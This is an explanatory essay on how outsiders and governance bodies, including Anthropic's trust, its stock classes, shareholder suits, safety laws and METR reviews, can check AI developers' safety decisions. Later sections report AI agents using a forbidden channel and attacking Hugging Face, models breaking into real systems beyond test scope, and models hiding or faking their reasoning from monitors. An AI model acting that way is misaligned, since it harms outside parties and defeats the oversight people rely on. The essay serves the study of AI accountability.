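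In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put growing pressure on this structure. Trustees with long careers elsewhere may cope with that pressure better than people who need Anthropic's goodwill. Bernanke does not need the position, and he has made unpopular decisions while markets were falling.

The trustees' technical knowledge is a weaker point. Anthropic told investors that the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stubbs, a member of a group of scientists that advises the government on national security, can probably follow a technical argument about a dangerous model. Still, the trust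 lost its best-known alignment researcher when Christiano left. He later joined OpenAI's safety committee.

Even if trustees don't understand every test themselves, they need to know whether the directors they choose do, which is difficult to judge without some expertise.

### A majority that lasted two months at most

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, includes the original timetable, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The board later grew to seven directors, and according to Zinner, in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of them.

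The trust filled enough seats for a majority only in April 2026, about 17 months after it first could have. In May one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post about the charter in force before the listing, presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October, which left six directors:

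| Director | Background | Who chose the director before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug maker Novartis | The trust |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president, who chairs the board | Common shareholders |
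| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders |

With one director missing, the board had three directors from the trust and three others, so its votes could tie. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. If the trust's directors had voted to delay a model that summer and the other three had voted against it, Dario Amodei could have decided the outcome. It is uncertain whether the charter adopted at the listing kept this rule.

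An older charter limited the trust in another way. For certain matters listed in a confidential agreement, it required the approval of either the investors' director or 61 percent of the board. Three of five directors is only 60 percent, so even after the trust had filled all its seats, its directors would have needed one more vote to approve any of those matters. The charter that loops examined no longer contained this rule.

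Anthropic phased in the trust's power to find problems in an untested design while the stakes were lower. That explains the original timetable, but not why the trust left seats empty once it could fill them. Good directors are hard to recruit, and the trustees may have preferred an empty seat to a poor choice. However, a body that takes 17 months to use its main power is unlikely to use it in time to affect a particular release.

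### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale. Only one of its five classes of stock is for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Special voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
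| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| T | The trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on a few limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for a director chosen by its newer investors, but those investors have lost that control because the founders can now decide all three seats.

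Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. The founders' votes protect the company from impatient investors. In the earlier example, shareholders who lost $5 billion because of a delay could not punish the founders for waiting. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, which reduces their personal gain from a rushed release.

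The objection is that two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, whose safety decisions are among those that most need checking. The pledge doesn't reduce their control, because Class F gives them the same 50.1 percent however many of their own shares they give away. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have also irrevocably given Dario Amodei their votes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

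Class F disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Public shareholders would then decide the general vote, but they could replace the board only slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another copy of a Reuters report, explains that the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes a board harder to replace. Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands, and staggered terms would slow a hostile takeover, but they would also slow shareholders who had lost confidence in the board for good reasons.

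### A safety resolution that every public shareholder supports

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish its safety test results before releasing a model. If every Class A shareholder votes for the proposal and the founders vote their Class F share against it, the proposal fails, with 499 of every 1,000 votes in favor and 501 against. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

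The real result would be worse for the proposal, because the founders also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, about 1.7 billion in total. He also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. At least a third of those are Class N, which leaves at most about 11.4 billion Class A shares. The founders therefore own roughly 15 percent of Class A. If they voted those shares against the proposal too, it would get only about 42 percent of the vote even if everyone else supported it.

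Public shareholders would have a better chance if the founders disagreed. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The safety proposal would then pass easily. However, seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so a deadlock requires at least one of them to abstain or leave.

Shareholders who first bought at the listing must also wait a long time before they can propose anything. Under the federal rule that the SEC wants to abolish, someone who bought a $25,000 stake would qualify in November 2027, probably too late for any meeting before 2028. The teacher's twenty shares were worth $1,778 at the 20 November closing price of $88.91, so she would need three more to reach the $2,000 minimum. She would also have to wait until November 2029.

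A shareholder could still ask a question at an annual meeting. Anthropic had not held one as a listed company by early December, so there was no record of how it treats shareholders' questions.

### The director whom employees can block

The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. One of the trust's four directors is the "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. It can do the same if the trust removes the designated director without alleging misconduct. Employees presumably vote through their Class E shares.

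The trust is guaranteed only three board seats, the same number as the founders. Its candidate gets the seventh seat only if the committee or the employees accept that person.

Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq allows an executive to serve on this committee because Anthropic is a controlled company, a status that KSL attributes to the trust's formal power over the board.

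A sensible argument for this arrangement is that a vote at Anthropic could reveal staff opposition in advance, whereas OpenAI's directors learned what the staff thought only after firing Sam Altman. The arrangement also makes it harder for a few unelected trustees to take over the company on a whim.

But employees are poor judges of a dispute between trustees and management. They work for the managers, and many own shares that could lose value during a long delay. Employees worried about safety might support the trust, but some of the most worried may have left. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. Someone who left in protest to work at another developer, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, would lose their vote.

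### Who can amend or end the trust

Anthropic's original design let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, a machine-written summary of an older charter, the threshold reached 85 percent of the voting power in November 2025. The same charter offered an alternative threshold of 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock.

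These figures may be out of date. After Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. The Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

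Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement on 26 October, according to Rijo. Two days later, Mowshowitz concluded from the statement that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. He may have meant the vote on the designated director, which would let them deny the trust its majority, or a power to change the trust itself, which would be far more serious. It is still unclear who can amend or end the trust now that Anthropic is listed, and whether the 85 percent threshold still applies.

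If it does, the result depends on which votes count.

- **The founders' Class F share counts.** Investors could never reach 85 percent without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percent of the total, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. Since they already own roughly 15 percent of Class A, they would have to persuade holders of about 65 percent of the rest.
- **Only Class A counts.** The founders could not end the trust without overwhelming support from investors. Their own shares might be just enough to stop investors from ending it, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

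If some version of the founders' alternative route survived, it would matter most, because the trust would depend on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to check.

Critics originally worried that investors would override the trust. The listing seems to have reduced that danger, because the founders can now outvote the investors, but the danger from the founders has grown.

The power to end the trust could shift again when the founders leave. If Class F disappeared and an 85 percent rule remained, Class A holders could end the trust by themselves. Amazon and Google might add votes indirectly, because their shares generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

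Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit even if the share went to someone with no commitment to the mission. This would protect directors who chose to be cautious, as the public benefit form itself does, without restraining careless ones.

### What the trustees learn and whether they use it

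Loops gives two examples of actions that the charter requires trustees to be notified of in advance: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The notice presumably gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect.

It is unclear whether the trustees can do more. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as able to block important company decisions. Anthropic's 2023 description mentioned only that the trust would receive notice. A direct veto over releases would make the trust much more like OpenAI's safety committee, but the report could instead be describing the trust's power to act through its directors.

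The trustees reportedly hear about model launches in advance, meet Anthropic's leaders, and had some role in the limited release of Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. Their role in that release is the closest parallel to the two delays at OpenAI that Zico Kolter described under oath, but the evidence is weaker. The trustees may have pressed for limits, or managers may have consulted them about limits they already favored. A dated request from the trustees and management's original plan would show which happened.

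The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both, so the committee may be its best way to influence safety decisions. Neither comes from AI research, although Narasimhan runs a drug company and should be familiar with testing a product before release. As part-time directors, they would need a lot of expert help to examine a model's test results.

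The trust would be most useful when caution costs Anthropic money, and the company's suppliers have some influence over how much. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports, and Broadcom has agreed to cover up to $42 billion of chip rent in exchange for notes, a form of debt. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but those issued during what the agreement calls a breach period carry 13 percent. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a revenue target, the company could lose financing when it most needed the money.

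Anthropic nevertheless looks able to afford a delay for now. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, much less than the $117 billion it expected to keep from the share sales. A delay would be harder to afford in the longer term, since its commitments total roughly $900 billion. Zinner also notes that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has pressured Anthropic.

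Trustees who wanted Anthropic to slow down even if its competitors did not would also be opposing its stated plans. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. The trustees might agree with that policy, in which case their support for a release would be little evidence of whether they could have stopped it.

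### What Anthropic discloses

The listing forced Anthropic to disclose much more about its governance. On 7 October, loops called on the company to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might affect how the trust appoints directors. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the trust as opaque, with undisclosed rules. On 26 October, after operating the trust for about three years without publishing its rules, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and another agreement covering the founders' company.

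The company also filed contracts with its suppliers but blacked out large parts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. Outsiders can therefore see that slow growth could cost Anthropic money, but not how slow it would have to be.

The trust's published rules don't show how the trustees use them. According to loops, the trust isn't required to make any public filings about its agreement, and trustees can question managers and receive notices without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees asked anything difficult.

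The main exception is Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". The company assesses its own progress on five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. The trustees then add about two pages of commentary.

This puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on annual reporting, since OpenAI had shown no sign of its own first report by early December. The trustees' pages also give outsiders a regular statement from the body that is supposed to judge the company. The pages would be more useful if they always covered facts such as how many notices the trustees received, whether the company refused any request for information, and whether it changed a release because of the trustees. The trustees could report all of this without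 publishing dangerous test results.

### Taking an unfinished test to the trust

Suppose Anthropic planned to release a model three weeks before its staff finished testing whether it could help people build weapons. **Access** would be as limited as at OpenAI. Four trustees and six directors could discuss the plan privately. The teacher with twenty shares and her neighbour with none would both be excluded from that discussion, and the vote she gained from the listing can't change the result.

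The trustees would do fairly well on **information** if they received notice of the launch and asked about the tests. But like OpenAI's committee, they would struggle if managers described incomplete testing as complete, and they would need some technical help to spot a gap in a well-written summary.

The trustees are well placed to question Anthropic's managers. If the managers gave a poor answer, the trustees could return the next day and speak to the directors they had elected. But unless the trust has a direct veto, the managers could release a model while the trustees were still waiting for a better answer.

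The trust is weakest at imposing **consequences** when a release is imminent. It could urge its directors to demand a delay, but with one seat empty they would not have a majority. It could replace directors who refused, but finding good replacements takes time, and employees might reject one of the replacements. Those powers could change who runs Anthropic and how much testing it does over a year or two. If a release were three weeks away, the trust would depend mainly on persuasion, and the founders could probably release the model if they were determined to.

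## What outsiders learn through regulators, courts and reviewers

Much of what the public knows about the forums comes from outside them. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee revealed its two requests for delays only when he testified at a trial. Attorneys general made public the committee's power to halt a release, and securities law required Anthropic to disclose how its trust works. But most of these outside routes provide information without any power to change safety decisions, and several send that information to officials rather than the public.

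| Route | Who can use it | What it can force a company to provide | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of charities | State attorneys general | Answers and records from a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation | Mainly the attorneys general |
| Lawsuits | Anyone with a legal claim | Documents, and testimony under oath | The parties, and the public if the case reaches trial |
| Inspection of records | Shareholders with a proper purpose | Mostly formal board records | The shareholder, often in confidence |
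| AI safety laws | Regulators, sometimes tipped off by employees | Safety policies, reports on new models, incident reports | The public for the first two, officials for the third |
| Securities disclosure | The SEC and investors | Facts that matter to investors in a listed company | Everyone |
| Outside review | Reviewers the company lets in | Only what the company has agreed to | Everyone, minus what the company redacts |

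### Attorneys general and trials

An attorney general who supervises charities can demand records and go to court if a charity neglects its purpose. This gives California and Delaware power over OpenAI because a charity appoints the company's directors. The two states probably have little such power over Anthropic, whose trust is a purpose trust and not a charity, and none over the safety decisions of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX.

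The two attorneys general obtained real commitments from OpenAI, but they have told the public almost nothing about any particular safety decision. The public doesn't know, for example, whether they asked what the safety committee heard before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The scope of the committee's veto is also unclear, because OpenAI has not said what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could settle this by publishing the relevant contract wording.

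A lawsuit can reveal facts that a company would not volunteer, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. *Musk v. Altman* produced Ilya Sutskever's account of the 2023 firing and Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays. But Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the events, and the plaintiff was one of the richest people in the world and ran a competing AI developer. Lawyers also ask only about what helps their case, which may be why Kolter never named the two models. The teacher's neighbour could not bring a suit like this over an unfinished safety test, because he would normally have to show that the model had already hurt him.

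### Shareholders' rights to see records and sue directors

Shareholders have two further legal rights they can use between meetings. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, can inspect some of a company's records. The law sets no minimum holding, so the teacher's twenty shares would be enough, though she would need some evidence for her suspicion and probably a lawyer.

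Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders are now mostly limited to a fixed list of records, which includes board and committee minutes, the materials directors received for those meetings, and financial statements. Before the change, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails as well. They can now go beyond the list only in limited cases, for example if the company kept no minutes or if the shareholder shows a compelling need and gives clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. The company can also insist that the shareholder keep the records confidential.

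The change matters a great deal for safety decisions. If managers overruled their testers, they probably argued about it in emails and chat messages. The board minutes might record only that the board "received an update on model releases", or nothing if the decision never reached the board.

Minutes that don't mention an issue can still help shareholders, because they have a second right. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 Delaware case, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. They must show more than bad judgment, either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

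Most of these claims fail, but one of the best-known successes involved safety. In 2015 three people died after eating contaminated Blue Bell ice cream. A shareholder inspected the company's records and found no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let the case go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a similar suit against Boeing's directors ended in a $237.5 million settlement.

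No decided case seems to apply *Caremark* to the safety of an AI model. A claim against Anthropic's directors would have the best chance, since AI models are nearly all the company sells. Alphabet's directors could say that they oversee many important businesses. Such claims are also strongest when a company has broken a law, and until recently few laws covered advanced AI. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas, so other rules apply to them.

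These suits also come only after the harm, and most settle before anyone testifies. In July 2025 Meta's current and former directors settled an $8 billion claim over users' privacy on the second day of the trial, before Mark Zuckerberg testified. But a settlement can change the forums themselves, as when Alphabet agreed to create a risk committee to end the antitrust suit.

Anthropic's listing also gave smaller shareholders a way to sue that is specific to public benefit corporations. Delaware lets shareholders sue over whether directors have balanced profit against other people's interests, but only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the closing price on 20 November, $2 million would buy about 22,500 Anthropic shares. A small fund could afford that and could accuse the board of ignoring the people a model might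 harm. It would struggle to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

### What safety laws make companies disclose

Outsiders learn more from safety laws than from any corporate governance forum, because they don't need to own shares to read what the laws make companies publish. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its disclosure rules to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

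In the teacher's example, the company would have had to publish something about its weapons tests when it released the model in March. The teacher could have read it three months before the meeting, and so could her neighbour. It might not have mentioned that managers overruled the testers, but she and her neighbour would have had a statement to check.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year, starting in 2027.

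The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but this counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior. The attack on Hugging Face, which the public learned about because the victim disclosed it, seems to have injured nobody. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and around 700 took part in the attack. Lawyers could argue at length about whether this was deception, and whether the cyber tests the agents were taking were designed to bring it out.

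Employees who assess or manage these risks have some protection if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting and share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. This part of the law directly strengthens a governance forum by giving directors a source of information that managers don't control.

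New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice explains one way to meet them. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, report serious incidents (within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach) and, in many cases, use independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed that chapter in 2025, while Meta declined. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. That is a much more serious threat than California's maximum of $1 million per violation,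 which is one five-thousandth of the $5 billion that a delay costs shareholders in the earlier example. However, most of what the AI Office receives stays confidential.

SB 53 mostly holds companies to standards they write themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations, but in the narrower framework it wrote for legal compliance, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized Anthropic for being the first company to write a weaker framework of this kind, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger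 SB 53 than California passed.

A law that penalizes companies only for breaking their promises can't do much about one that has made very few, though it is reasonable to want flexibility while the science is changing so fast. Congress could also override the state laws. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, would have replaced significant parts of them.

Calvin got a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, without owning a share or attending a meeting. He posted a list of nine complaints, and Amodei answered at length in public, conceding that the company could have handled some matters better. Few shareholders in Schwartz-Ziv's data received anything so specific. But Amodei was free to ignore him, so the reply doesn't meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

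### What listed companies must tell investors

Listed companies must describe the main risks to their business and update the description when those risks change. Anthropic's prospectus showed how much a first listing can reveal, but later disclosures tend to become routine. A warning that models "could behave in unexpected ways" is true of every developer, so outsiders can't learn from it whether a particular test went badly.

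The rules become more useful once a risk has come true. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' data, but Alphabet's quarterly reports said that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a listed developer that knows a model has escaped but describes escape as only a possibility could face an expensive lawsuit.

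However, the standard is what matters to a reasonable investor. An unfinished weapons test might not meet it if the model is selling well and nobody has misused it. OpenAI is a private company, so it files no such reports.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can examine claims that companies are legally required to publish but not to have checked. The best-documented example is METR's work on Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to their models.

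Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues that a catastrophe is unlikely to result from misaligned models, which are models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report's reasons are that Anthropic's models probably can't do much serious harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

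On 20 October METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the document, including material missing from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied on that document alone, so they did not check Anthropic's claims against its raw data.

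The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reasoning makes their agreement less reassuring, because each new model is more capable than the last. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility of a sudden change in capabilities.

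The public version also left out examples that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither, and METR made only small changes after Anthropic commented.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed a section on AI automating research and development in an earlier risk report. Anthropic had based part of its case on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

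Anthropic then gave the reviewers much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a report on a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Three weeks later METR published two documents based on greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

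The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that this access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative, because it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw far more in November than in October, when it had seen little and could publish its whole review, but the public had to take more of the November argument on trust.

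Anthropic has a fair reason for the redactions, since helping competitors go faster could be dangerous, but the redactions also protect its business. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this may not be enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A reviewer's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgment, and other researchers need to see the evidence to assess that verdict themselves.

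### How independent the reviewers are

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These staff work in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

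It is reasonable to worry that METR's reviewers are too friendly with the companies they review, but their reviews don't read like favors. METR's lack of authority is a stronger objection. A bank supervisor has the legal power to order a bank to change. METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but there is no public sign that any of its reviews has delayed a model.

Even so, preparing for a reviewer can uncover things the company had missed. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering records for METR, it noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts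 and found no others as serious.

Government testers are more independent of the companies. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had gone beyond the scope of its tests in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so its report also exposed a weakness in its own procedures. Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident quiet, and in October it published its own study alongside a second one from AISI.

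### What employees told Axios

Outsiders also get some information from unofficial sources through the press. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources on debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

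OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Accounts from two dozen anonymous people with knowledge of the debates don't show how many employees share these fears, and outsiders can't check which models or tests these people had in mind. SB 53 also doesn't protect people for talking to journalists, which gives the best-informed people a good reason to say little.

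The story still raised the question of how to oversee models that are never released, which the forums are badly placed to answer. Some insiders favor keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Without a release, OpenAI's safety committee could not use its clearest power, which is over release decisions, and SB 53 would not require a public report on the new model. California would still get its confidential summaries of internal risk, but the public might learn about the most dangerous models only from leaks or from another victim.

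### Why outside scrutiny needs the forums

None of these routes could have given the teacher both an answer and a delay in March. A court might order a company to stop something, but only if there were a plaintiff with a claim and enough time to hear it. Regulators can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. METR can say that an argument is weak. OpenAI's safety committee, which is a governance forum, is the only body known to have made a company wait.

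Governance forums depend on what managers tell them, and outside scrutiny can correct for that. A director who had read METR's October review would know to ask why the monitoring looked weaker in the full report than in the public one. She would also have a selfish reason to ask and to make sure the minutes record the answer, because she could be sued for failing in her oversight duties.

A simple improvement would be for reviewers to give their full findings to directors as well as managers, as financial auditors already do. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires and oversees the auditor, can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and must have a way to receive employees' complaints. METR could similarly give OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees the evidence it has to keep from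 those companies' competitors.

Fan and Nguyen, whose work on startup governance appears in the first section, propose requiring AI companies to have a board safety committee. The main advantage is that a company could not abolish the committee when it became inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI already have one, but Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do not.

Confidentiality is the easiest objection to answer because directors, like Anthropic's trustees, can read test results in private. A rule could still require a short public statement of what the committee reviewed and whether it changed anything. Security is a more serious concern because a spy or thief could target each extra person who sees how a model could help build a weapon. Still, three or four directors reading documents in a secure room add little risk at a company where many researchers already have access. Directors who run other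 businesses, including customers of the developer, would need stricter rules.

The cost of a committee matters for a startup with thirty employees, but lawmakers could exempt small companies with a revenue threshold, as California did for the heavier duties in SB 53. The largest developers could easily afford a committee and its own experts. Delayed releases would be a greater burden for them, but the reason to have the committee is so that it can delay a release when a test is incomplete.

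A law that only required the committee to exist would achieve very little, because the committee might seldom meet. The committee would need notice of releases and of important training runs and internal uses, staff who don't report to the chief executive, and the power to make managers wait. Even then, the founder's votes at Meta or SpaceX would decide who sat on the board that appoints the committee. Lawmakers could let the other shareholders elect the committee, but those shareholders may want the model released even sooner than the founder does.
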